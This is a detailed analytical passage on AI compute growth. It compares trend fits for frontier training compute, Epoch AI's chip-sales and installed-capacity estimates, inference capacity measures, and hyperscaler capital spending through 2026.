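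The 2010 break date is based on the history of the field. By then researchers commonly trained models on graphics chips, and deep networks were doing best on some tasks and starting to be used in speech recognition. The more usual date is 2012, when the image model AlexNet won a major competition. Using 2012 instead barely changed the results.

The researchers chose the late 2015 break based on the data. Starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models of the time. The researchers treated these as a separate, large-scale trend. It included only 16 models, whose compute doubled every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3x a year.

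The researchers first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They disclosed this and tried lower thresholds, which moved the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The doubling time therefore does not depend much on where the line between the groups falls. This does not establish that there were two groups, and the researchers said they were not confident of the distinction. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, includes the eras among its more speculative claims.

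The break around 2010 has held up, but the large-scale trend has not. If training compute had grown 2.3x a year from GPT-3, the largest model would have used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when GPT-4 came out and 2 × 10²⁵ when Grok 4 did. GPT-4 used about 6 times as much as that trend implied, and Grok 4 more than 20 times as much. In 2024, Epoch AI replaced its old definition of large-scale models with the running top ten and still found a slowdown, but only to about 4x a year. Lohn, counting only models within 10% of the previous record, also found slower growth after about 2017. *Scaling AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the same slowdown.

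Much of the gap between the 2.3x annual growth estimated for 2016 to 2022 and the 5x in later studies comes from two 2017 programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, so comparing the two figures overstates how much growth sped up after ChatGPT. The old estimate for AlphaGo Zero was about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, two-thirds of the total for GPT-3, which came out three years later. Such a high value early in the period raises the start of the trend line and flattens its slope.

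Epoch AI excluded both programs from its preferred fit in 2024, reasoning that most of their compute went into playing games to generate training data. Including them lowers the estimate of recent frontier growth from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times less than before, perhaps because it no longer counts the compute used to play the games.

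An earlier study, by contrast, overestimated growth. In 2018 two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Hernandez, fitted a trend to 15 models from 2012 to 2018 and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5x a year. Their sample ended with the AlphaGo programs. Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) calculated that continuing that trend would have required a model about 100 times the size of GPT-3.

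### One example on ten models

The ten models below, the largest of each year in Epoch AI's dated table, make these effects easy to follow. Llama 3.1 405B tied with GPT-4o for 2024 and is the better choice because Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's compute from its benchmark scores.

| Published | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | GNMT, a translation system (Google) | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
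| July 2017 | JFT, an image model (Google) | 8.4 × 10²⁰ |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101, an image model (Facebook) | 8.7 × 10²¹ |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar, a game-playing system (DeepMind) | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| September 2021 | FLAN 137B (Google) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| June 2022 | Minerva, built on PaLM (Google) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
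| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The first row of the next table shows the growth factors from fitting the straight line and the bent line, without a jump. The other rows show the same fits after one change to the sample.

| Sample | No break | Break at the start of 2020 | Break on 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 4.1x | 3.7x, then 4.2x | 3.9x, then 4.6x |
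| Without Grok 4 | 3.9x | 3.9x, then 3.9x | 4.0x, then 3.4x |
| Without JFT | 3.7x | 2.8x, then 4.2x | 3.3x, then 5.1x |
| AlphaGo Zero, at its old estimate, in place of JFT | 3.3x | 2.1x, then 4.1x | 2.7x, then 5.7x |

With all ten models, growth appears to speed up a little after ChatGPT's release. But letting the trend line bend there reduces the squared distances by only 1.4%. That lowers the BIC by 0.14, while the extra parameter raises it by 2.3, so the single straight line has the lower BIC.

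Dropping Grok 4, whose estimate is partly extrapolated from Grok 3, turns the speed-up into a slowdown. Dropping the 2017 image model, which is furthest below the trend line, makes the speed-up larger. Restoring AlphaGo Zero's old value makes the growth factor rise from 2.7x before the November 2022 break to 5.7x after it, even though no estimate for any model after 2017 has changed. The old value is high, which flattens the line before the break, so the line has to climb more steeply afterward to reach the recent models.

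A break in November 2022 does not lower the BIC in any of the four samples. But the penalty is small for ten models, and in the sample with the old AlphaGo Zero estimate, the break raises the BIC by at most one point. An analyst using that estimate and slightly more models could have reported a speed-up after ChatGPT in good faith.

### How much of a speed-up the data could hide

Some defensible choices give faster growth after 2022. Growth rises from 3.9x to 4.6x among the ten models that were each the largest of their year, and it also rises when that sample's lowest point is removed. None of these speed-ups is statistically significant when tested against a single trend line. The only breaks the larger studies support are slowdowns around 2018 and 2020.

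Failing to detect a change in trend is weak evidence against a modest speed-up. Three years of growth at 4x followed by three at 6x average 4.9x a year, which is indistinguishable from Epoch AI's steady 5x for frontier language models. In the ten-model example, the 90% interval for growth after November 2022 runs from about 2x to 11x a year, and the fit would have detected a change only if the growth factor had roughly tripled at that date. Those figures assume that the compute estimates are right and that the errors are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. Epoch AI's much larger sample of notable models gave a similarly wide interval for recent growth, from 1.5x to 11.8x for February 2022 to May 2024.

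The data also end in September 2025. For 2026, the only direct evidence concerns one company. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a reason Anthropic's models were improving more quickly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

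Doubling the pace of benchmark gains through training compute alone would require compute to grow roughly 16x a year, which is above even the wide interval from the ten models. Growth in training compute could have risen by half after 2022 without showing up in these samples, but a rise to 16x a year would have shown up.

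## Chip sales and installed computing capacity

Estimates of the computing power used to train individual models leave out developers' experiments and any model whose developer discloses too little. Sales of AI chips cover both, because a chip adds to its maker's revenue however the buyer uses it. They also include chips that run finished models for customers, so they measure the computing power the whole industry has bought, only part of which is used for training.

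Epoch AI produced nearly all of the available estimates. It estimates that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew 2.3x a year from 2019, and that capacity from all the main chipmakers grew 3.3x a year from 2022. These rates measure different things, so the gap between them is poor evidence that growth sped up. The more useful year-by-year figures show very fast growth in 2023, then growth at roughly the pre-2023 rate.

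### From revenue to chips

Nvidia publishes its data center revenue every quarter, but not how many chips of each type it sold. To estimate how much Nvidia computing power was in operation, Epoch AI combined the revenue with a dataset of known AI clusters. It counted the chips of each type in clusters that began operating each month and multiplied each count by that chip's estimated price, which it assumed fell 30% per year after launch. It also shifted the revenue three months later to allow for the time between selling a chip and switching it on.

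Most clusters are missing from the dataset, so Epoch AI scaled up the chip counts from known clusters to match Nvidia's revenue. For example, if the known clusters that opened in a quarter held $1 billion of Nvidia chips and Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $5 billion, it would multiply the number of chips of each type by five. In practice, the known clusters accounted for about 20% of revenue. Epoch AI then multiplied the chip counts by each chip's peak speed and subtracted chips that had probably failed, assuming an average life of five years.

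The estimate for the end of 2024 was 3.9 × 10²¹ operations a second, or about 4 million H100s (90% interval 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹). Growth since 2019 was 2.3x a year (interval 2.2x to 2.5x). Changing the delay to one or six months, or the average life to three or nine years, barely affected the growth rate. The narrow interval reflects only which clusters are in the dataset and doesn't allow for the chance that the missing 80% use a different mix of chips.

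Epoch AI later estimated sales directly, by quarter and chip type, from revenue, other company disclosures and analysts' reports. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold 422,000 H100s and H200s (a later version of the H100) in the last quarter of 2023, with a range of 356,000 to 501,000. At $25,000 each, they would have cost $10.6 billion.

The evidence for other makers is thinner. Epoch AI infers the number of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. AMD's figures have ranges like Nvidia's. For Amazon and Huawei, Epoch AI has little more than rough annual totals, which it seems to have spread evenly over the year. Its table lists exactly 125,000 Amazon Trainium2 chips and 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips for every quarter of 2024. Epoch AI calls its figures for Amazon's older chips "more speculative" and warns readers not to take Huawei's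 ranges too literally. The figures for these two companies can't show when growth changed within a year.

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

To add up chips of different types, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents based on how many 8-bit operations each can do per second at peak speed.

Measured in H100 equivalents, Nvidia's older A100 counts as 0.32, Google's TPU v5e as 0.20 and its TPU v6e as 0.93. Nvidia's B200 and B300, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, each count as about 2.5. Google's 405,000 TPU v6e chips in the first quarter of 2025 were therefore equivalent to about 376,000 H100s.

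Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that cumulative AI chip sales had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power use, not counting the rest of the data centers.

### Why 2.3x and 3.3x are not a before and after

The 2.3x figure is for the stock of Nvidia chips in operation from 2019 to 2024. Epoch AI describes the 3.3x figure as growth in available computing capacity, but it fitted the trend to the capacity sold each quarter, which is a flow. The two periods overlap, so both figures include the 2023 surge.

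The 3.3x figure covers more makers, whose data start at different dates. Epoch AI has figures for Nvidia from the start of 2022, for Google from late 2022, and for AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so the total jumps in the first quarter of 2024 partly because those three are added. Epoch AI left the jump in, reasoning that the three made less than 10% of AI chips then and that the effect on growth was probably minimal. In its own table, however, they account for 25% of the capacity sold that quarter.

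A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the table's figures for the 14 complete quarters from April 2022 to September 2025 gives growth of 3.9x a year for all makers, 3.6x for Nvidia and Google, and 3.3x for Nvidia alone. Some of the difference is real, because Google's shipments grew faster than Nvidia's. Adding the incomplete quarters at either end lowers the figure for all makers to 3.4x, close to Epoch AI's 3.3x. The choice of makers and quarters therefore changes the growth factor by about 0.5 in either direction, and Epoch AI's 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x includes all of these results.

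### Nvidia's sales from 2018 to 2024

The next table makes a fairer comparison by showing one quantity for one maker, the capacity Nvidia added each year. The installed-base column comes from the yearly change in Epoch AI's estimate of chips in operation, converted at the H100's 16-bit peak, and the sales column comes from its quarterly sales table.

| Year | Added to installed base (thousand H100-equivalents) | Growth factor | Sold (thousand H100-equivalents) | Growth factor |
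|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | | | |
| 2019 | 28 | 1.2x | | |
| 2020 | 83 | 2.9x | | |
| 2021 | 200 | 2.4x | | |
| 2022 | 530 | 2.7x | 270 | |
| 2023 | 580 | 1.1x | 1,100 | 4.1x |
| 2024 | 2,500 | 4.3x | 3,300 | 3.0x |

The sales figure for 2022 lacks January. Including it would lower the growth factor for 2023 to about 3.8x.

The installed-base and sales methods give very different results for 2022 and 2023. The installed-base figures show almost no growth in 2023 and a surge in 2024, whereas the sales figures show the surge in 2023. Part of the difference comes from the time it takes to install chips. Known clusters with H100s were also rare in early 2023, so the installed-base method converted much of that year's revenue into A100s, which supply less computing power per dollar.

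For 2022, the installed-base method gives almost twice as much Nvidia capacity as the sales table. The most likely reason is that the installed-base method cuts a chip's price by 30% a year. This halves the price after two years, so the same revenue implies twice as many chips. The sales table instead values an A100 at $12,000 throughout 2022 and 2023. The two methods give roughly the same total by the end of 2024. The sales table is the better guide to timing because it doesn't depend on when outsiders noticed a cluster.

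The installed-base figures are the only ones that cover the whole market for Nvidia's chips before 2022. The 2018 row is the weakest, because the dataset behind it aimed to include only the 20 largest clusters for years before 2019. No comparable figures exist for Google, although Epoch AI's earlier work suggested that TPUs might supply about as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips. If Google was adding computing capacity faster or slower than Nvidia's customers before 2022, the figures for Nvidia alone give the wrong growth rate for the industry. Epoch AI started its sales data in 2022 mainly because less information is available about earlier years. It also points out that when the stock of chips is growing fast, the last two years of sales make up most of it.

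From 2019 to 2022, Nvidia's yearly additions to computing capacity grew 2.7x a year if the installed-base figure for 2022 is right, or about 2.2x if the sales figure is. These are the closest available estimates of growth before ChatGPT.

### The surge in 2023

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that quarterly additions to global AI computing capacity grew roughly 6x in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI, October 2026).

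Nvidia's sales also surged, from the equivalent of 77,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 to 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023, which is 5.8 times as many. Year-over-year growth peaked at 6.2x in the first quarter of 2024, fell to 3.2x the next quarter, and then stayed between 2.4x and 3.0x until September 2025.

Nvidia's sales were almost flat just before ChatGPT came out, at about 71,000, 74,000 and 77,000 H100-equivalents in the last three quarters of 2022. The company was switching chip generations, and sales of the A100 fell while the H100 was only beginning to ship. Some of the growth in 2023 made up for that pause.

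The surge is much less striking over a longer period. Nvidia added an estimated 200,000 H100-equivalents in 2021. If that number had grown 2.5x a year, it would have reached about 3.1 million in 2024, close to the 3.3 million Nvidia actually sold. However, the 2021 estimate may be too high, because it comes from the method that probably overstates 2022. If the true 2021 figure was half as large, Nvidia's 2024 sales were about twice what 2.5x annual growth would have produced.

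The surge had two causes: demand after ChatGPT and the H100, which Nvidia had designed and started selling before ChatGPT existed. Epoch AI's table lists about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022. Between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, the number of Nvidia chips rose 2.7x and the average computing power of a chip rose 2.2x. On a logarithmic scale, the faster chips account for a little under half of the increase in total computing power.

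The same split gives a very different result for 2025. The next table uses four units to compare growth in Nvidia's quarterly sales over two twelve-month periods, calculated from Epoch AI's sales table and its fixed prices and power ratings.

| Unit | Last quarter of 2022 to last quarter of 2023 | Third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.7x | 0.97x |
| Power the chips draw | 4.0x | 1.9x |
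| Cost at the table's prices | 4.6x | 1.7x |
| Peak 8-bit computing power | 5.8x | 2.9x |

In 2025 Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips than in 2024, but they had almost three times the computing power because most buyers had switched to the much faster Blackwell chips. Growth in chip numbers, electrical power and spending slowed more sharply than growth in computing power.

Comparing spending with computing power gets harder as buyers use more chips of their own design. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e provided 5.8 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 provided 4.4 times as much. It puts the cost of a TPU v6e at about $4,100, against $25,000 for an H100. Google buys its chip from a supplier, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's much higher selling price. A company that moves money from Nvidia's chips to its own can add computing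 power faster without spending more.

### Growth since 2024

Sales by all the makers in each of the first three quarters of 2025 were 2.7 to 2.9 times their level a year earlier. Growth has probably slowed since then, because Juniewicz and You found an average of 2.5x a year over the longer period that runs into 2026. Epoch AI found some evidence of further slowing after 2024, but it was not statistically significant.

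A pause between chip generations, like the one in 2022, could also explain the lower growth factor. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, had begun shipping by the time of the analysis, but the company recorded no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July 2026. A surge in Rubin sales could raise the growth factor again, at least for a year.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the quarter before. Because Google was also switching to more powerful TPU models, the computing power of the shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, cite the jump as one of the things supporting the 2.5x trend.

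Google's quarterly shipments grew 2.5x in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from about 800,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's earlier table. That is an ordinary annual increase, even though shipments doubled between the second and third quarters, a rate that would amount to 16x a year if it continued. In the year to the second quarter, they had grown only about 1.6x. Quarterly shipments depend heavily on when a new chip reaches full production, so a single quarter is weak evidence of a speed-up.

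One figure from outside Epoch AI is close to its estimates. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) at the end of September 2026. That was 146% more than a year earlier, or about 2.5 times as much. The report doesn't give the number format behind the figure, which also covers installed capacity in only one country. China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, by Epoch AI's count.

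### Counting clusters and data centers

Researchers can check the sales figures by counting the computing power at individual sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the computing power of the leading clusters grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2025, a little faster than the 2.3x for Nvidia's installed base. Clusters of more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and by 2025 xAI's Colossus had 200,000.

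The check is only partly independent, because Epoch AI took the mix of chips in its installed-base estimate from the same cluster dataset. A bias toward one kind of chip would therefore affect both results. The count is still useful because it is based on sites rather than revenue, and so doesn't depend on scaling up to match Nvidia's accounts. But a single trend fitted to the whole period can't show whether growth changed after 2022.

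Epoch AI's data on the largest single data center starts only in August 2024, when a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, was the largest with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus passed it in early September with 100,000 and doubled in size by February 2025. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 in June 2025.

The data center record has grown about 3.3x a year, doubling every seven months, which is faster than the leading clusters or recent chip sales. That could mean that the biggest sites began to grow faster around 2024. But the cluster trend covers a group of leading systems, while the record follows only the largest site and so rises whenever one company finishes an unusually big project. Epoch AI also starts the record with the opening of Colossus, an unusually fast build, and has no comparable series for earlier years.

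If the largest site keeps growing faster than total sales, it will hold a growing share of the world's chips. One training run could then use more computing power even if the total grew no faster than before.

### How the unit changes the result

Peak 8-bit speed measures only part of a chip's performance. A chip running a trained model also has to hold the model and the user's conversation in memory and move that data quickly, and it often waits for data instead of computing. The problem is worse for AI agents, which keep a long record of their work during long tasks.

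Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. By this measure, the world's inference capacity grew 4.6x from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while its peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. Both figures describe the stock of chips sold so far.

The Russian press account *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the total computing capacity of AI chips grew 4.6x in a year, with a 90% interval of 4.2x to 5.1x. The interval reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind the makers shipped. The index behind the estimate assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process.

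Most of the gap between 4.6x and 2.6x comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 they supplied about 73% of the capacity for agent work but only 50% of peak computing power. In the index, Nvidia's GB300 system, which is built on the B300, scores eight times as high per chip as an H200, although the B300's peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times the H200's.

The index estimates what the hardware could do, and real performance can be much lower. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 system on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the system reached about half the speed the index predicted. The index also leaves out software, which is often less mature for newer chips. If the shortfall were the same for every chip, the growth factor would not change, but one test isn't enough to show that.

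The gap is also likely to narrow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. This is less than the stock's 4.6x growth, so that growth should slow. The change from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large. In Epoch AI's model, the next chip, Nvidia's Rubin-based VR200, has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

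## Capital spending in the hyperscalers' accounts

Outsiders have to estimate chip sales, but several of the biggest buyers of AI chips publish accounts. Analysts call Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hyperscalers because they run very large data centers. Each company files quarterly reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that include its capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips.

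Capex at the five hyperscalers hardly grew in 2023. It then grew about 70% a year, compared with roughly 30% a year between 2015 and 2020. Other large companies did not keep up, so a general rise in business investment can't explain the change. The five accounted for 13% of S&P 500 companies' capex in 2020 and 30% in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026), and analysts expect 52% by 2028.

### Cash purchases and finance leases

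The narrowest measure of capex is the cash a company paid for property and equipment during the period. It leaves out assets acquired through finance leases. A finance lease gives a company the use of an asset for most of the asset's life, so accountants treat it as a purchase paid for with a loan. The asset goes on the balance sheet at once, although the company pays little cash upfront. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting, and companies record its cost as a running expense.

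Companies treat finance leases differently in their headline capital spending figures. According to Epoch AI, Alphabet and Oracle report only cash purchases, while Meta adds its finance lease repayments. Microsoft adds the full value of new finance leases, along with equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Ignoring interest, a $10 billion data center under a ten-year finance lease, repaid at $1 billion a year, would add nothing to the headline figure under Alphabet's and Oracle's method, $1 billion a year under Meta's, and $10 billion at the start of the lease under Microsoft's.

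| Measure | Capex in year 1 | Capex in each of years 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash purchases only | $0 | $0 |
| Cash purchases plus lease repayments | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Cash purchases plus new finance leases | $10 billion | $0 |

The third measure is the best guide to when a company added capacity, and Epoch AI uses it for all five companies. It takes the numbers from the standardized tags that US companies must attach to figures in their SEC filings, so cash purchases are defined the same way for every company. For companies that don't use the right tag for new leases, such as Meta and Oracle, Epoch AI calculates new leases from changes in the leased assets on the balance sheet. Its totals leave out operating leases, so they understate how much capacity the companies added.

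The choice of measure matters most for Microsoft. The company paid $64.6 billion in cash for property and equipment in the fiscal year to June 2025. Replacing the second half of 2024 with the second half of 2025, using Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q2*, gives $83.1 billion for calendar 2025. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald of Platformonomics, gives $118 billion, including $29 billion of finance leases. The remaining $6 billion or so is probably equipment that Microsoft had received but not paid for. Many of Microsoft's finance leases are probably for buildings, although Fitzgerald describes such leases as mainly a way to finance servers. In June 2025 they had an average of 13 years left to run, and servers wear out much sooner than that.

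### Spending by company

The next table gives yearly capex including finance leases, in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Platformonomics, and the earlier years are worked back from them using its growth rates. The quarterly figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except Microsoft's, which comes from *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Finance.ua's Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud business.

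| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 92 | 51 | 114% |
| Amazon | | 84 | 135 | 79 | 118% |
| AWS alone | about 27 | 53 | 97 | 51 | 102% |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 35 | 80% |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 45 | about 30% |
| Four companies | | 251 | 416 | 210 | 84% |

Oracle is smaller and joined the boom later. In its fiscal year to May 2026, it had operating cash flow of $32.0 billion and free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so Oracle's capex was about $55.7 billion. MarketBeat reports that Oracle plans to spend about $70 billion the following year, net of some receipts.

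Totals for the years before ChatGPT are harder to find. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, gives $23.8 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2015, $94.2 billion in 2020 and $224 billion in 2024. These figures may be unreliable, because the accompanying text wrongly describes a 2025 forecast as the sum of all spending since 2015. The 2024 figure is 11% lower than Fitzgerald's, which suggests Voronoi leaves out finance leases.

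If the Voronoi totals are roughly right, capex grew 32% a year from 2015 to 2020 and 24% a year from 2020 to 2024. Because the second period includes the 2024 surge, growth from 2020 to 2023 must have been slower, at about 17% a year if the total rose by half in 2024.

### Growth rates from three starting years

John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that hyperscalers' quarterly capex had "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. This is true of the period as a whole, but the growth was not widespread until about a year after the launch. In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, raised its capex 45%, while AWS and Meta cut theirs and Google's stayed roughly flat. Platformonomics notes that Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to start building infrastructure much faster.

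Combined capital spending by Microsoft, AWS, Google and Meta grew by less than 11% in 2023. Microsoft spent about $28.5 billion in 2022, so if the other three had spent the same in 2022 as in 2023, the total would have risen 11%, from about $115 billion to $128 billion. Two of those three spent less in 2023 than in 2022. The totals count AWS rather than all of Amazon, to exclude the company's warehouses. On the same basis, spending grew 72% in 2024 and 71% in 2025.

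Epoch AI's estimate is close to this, at 72% a year (90% interval 66% to 78%). It comes from fitting a steady growth rate to the five companies' quarterly capex from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release, to the end of 2025. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* rounds the figure to 70%. The interval is narrow because spending followed a steady trend after the starting date, but it doesn't reflect the choice of that date, which falls during the 2023 lull. Epoch AI's data go back to the start of 2022, and including the earlier quarters would have lowered the growth rate.

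The table below shows how growth up to 2025 depends on the starting year. The 2020 row compares Voronoi's total with about $375 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is the sum of Alphabet's and Meta's own figures, Microsoft's cash purchases and Amazon's net purchases of $128.3 billion (operating cash flow of $139.5 billion minus free cash flow of $11.2 billion). The other two rows cover Google, AWS, Meta and Microsoft, and include leases.

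| Starting year | Increase by 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0x | 32% |
| 2022 | at most 3.3x | at most 49% |
| 2023 | 2.9x | 72% |

From 2020, capex grew no faster than it had from 2015 to 2020, because the slow years offset the fast ones. From 2023, it grew more than twice as fast. Neither rate alone is a good guide to ChatGPT's effect. The best single baseline is 2022, the last year before ChatGPT's release could have affected budgets. Growth from 2022 was faster than the earlier 32% but well below Epoch AI's 72%.

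The dip doesn't account for all of the later growth. If capex had kept growing 32% a year after 2022, it would have reached 2.3 times its 2022 level by 2025, but the actual increase was closer to threefold. Growth also stayed above 70% in 2025, when the comparison year was no longer weak and a rebound from one bad year would have faded.

Installing chips and training a model takes time, so the extra money that Google, AWS and Meta spent in 2024 came too late to start that year's faster rise in benchmark scores, although it could have helped sustain it. Only Microsoft's increase in 2023 came early enough.

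### What capex includes and leaves out

Companies don't report how much of their capex is for AI. Epoch AI uses executives' statements on earnings calls to infer that AI accounts for the growth in capex, but doesn't estimate AI's share. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes a recent $68 billion increase in Microsoft's physical assets mainly to AI-related purchases. Amazon's total is the least suitable for measuring AI spending, since almost $40 billion of it in 2025 went to businesses other than AWS, mainly retail, and AWS capex includes equipment for ordinary cloud customers.

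Much of the hyperscalers' capital spending goes to buildings and power equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, Google put about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers, which last much longer than the equipment. A company building many new sites can therefore spend a lot before it installs any chips.

Rising prices also inflate capex. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that sits next to the processor. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, this memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% by the spring of 2026. Three companies make most of the world's memory chips, and the investment bank Jefferies, cited in *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), says supply shortages have given them unprecedented power to raise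 prices. Some of the increase in spending in 2026 therefore went to higher prices rather than more computing power.

Capital spending also excludes a growing amount of capacity that the companies use but don't buy. Meta owns 20% of a $27 billion data center project in Louisiana and will record its payments for using the site as operating costs. Oracle has $75 billion in contracts under which customers pay for the chips in advance or supply their own, so Oracle doesn't have to raise the money for those chips. At the end of 2025 Amazon had signed leases worth $96.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to its annual report as reproduced by edgar.tools. By September 2026 Google had $152 billion of similar obligations, mostly leases, and had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

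These omissions have probably grown since 2022, which would make capex understate the recent speed-up. Higher memory prices have the opposite effect. No published figures show which effect is larger.

### From dollars to computing power

An increase in capex becomes an increase in AI computing power in three steps:

growth in compute = growth in capex × growth in the share spent on AI chips × growth in compute per chip dollar

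Here compute means the capacity of newly bought chips. Estimates of growth in compute per dollar, or price-performance, vary. In the leading AI clusters, it grew about 1.3x a year from 2019 to 2025. For Nvidia's chips, it grew 1.7x in the year to the third quarter of 2025, when buyers switched to Blackwell.

If the share spent on AI chips stays constant, capex growth of 1.7x a year gives

1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2x a year

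at the lower price-performance gain, and 2.9x at the higher one. Epoch AI's estimate for chip sales since 2024, about 2.5x a year, falls inside this range. On a logarithmic scale, the extra dollars account for a little under 60% of that growth. The rest is a combination of better chips, changes in the AI share and purchases by companies other than the hyperscalers.

The same calculation for 2015 to 2020, with capex growing 1.32x a year and price-performance improving 1.3x a year, gives compute growth of only 1.7x a year. Compute growth would therefore have sped up from about 0.8 doublings a year to 1.1. But additions to installed computing power from Nvidia chips were already growing 2.2x to 2.7x a year between 2019 and 2022. The most likely reason for the gap is that AI chips were taking up a growing share of data center owners' spending.

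A rising AI share of capex would also explain how chip sales could surge in 2023 while hyperscaler capex was nearly flat. If a company spends $30 billion a year and raises the share that goes to AI chips from 10% to 40%, its AI chip purchases quadruple from $3 billion to $12 billion with no change in capex. Meta was shifting its spending toward AI in 2023 while cutting the total. Some of the surge also came from buyers outside this group.

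AI's share of a company's capital spending can't rise above 100%. Google told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex in the third quarter of 2026 went into technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. Once AI takes most of the budget, chip purchases can grow quickly only if the whole budget does. This may be why spending growth sped up sharply after 2023 while growth in computing power returned to roughly its earlier rate. The faster spending made up for growth that had come from moving money out of ordinary servers, and some of it only kept compute growing as fast as before.

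### Plans and results for 2026

Companies raised their spending plans during 2026. The table gives the capex guidance Fitzgerald collected, in billions of dollars. Microsoft doesn't forecast calendar years, so its January figure is his estimate.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 | 195 to 205 |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | 130 to 145 | 135 to 145 |
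| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720 to 745 | 720 to 740 |

Microsoft lowered its plan in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less. Analysts had underestimated the total by more than the companies had. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for 2026 AI capex rose from roughly $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

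Epoch AI extended its capital spending trend to $770 billion for all five companies in 2026 and noted that company plans were lower. First-quarter spending was $156.1 billion, close to the projected $155.1 billion, according to Bogaart and colleagues. By October, the other four companies' plans and Oracle's spending in its latest fiscal year added up to between $776 billion and $796 billion. Meeting the October plans would mean growth of 73% to 78% over 2025, slightly faster than Epoch AI's trend.

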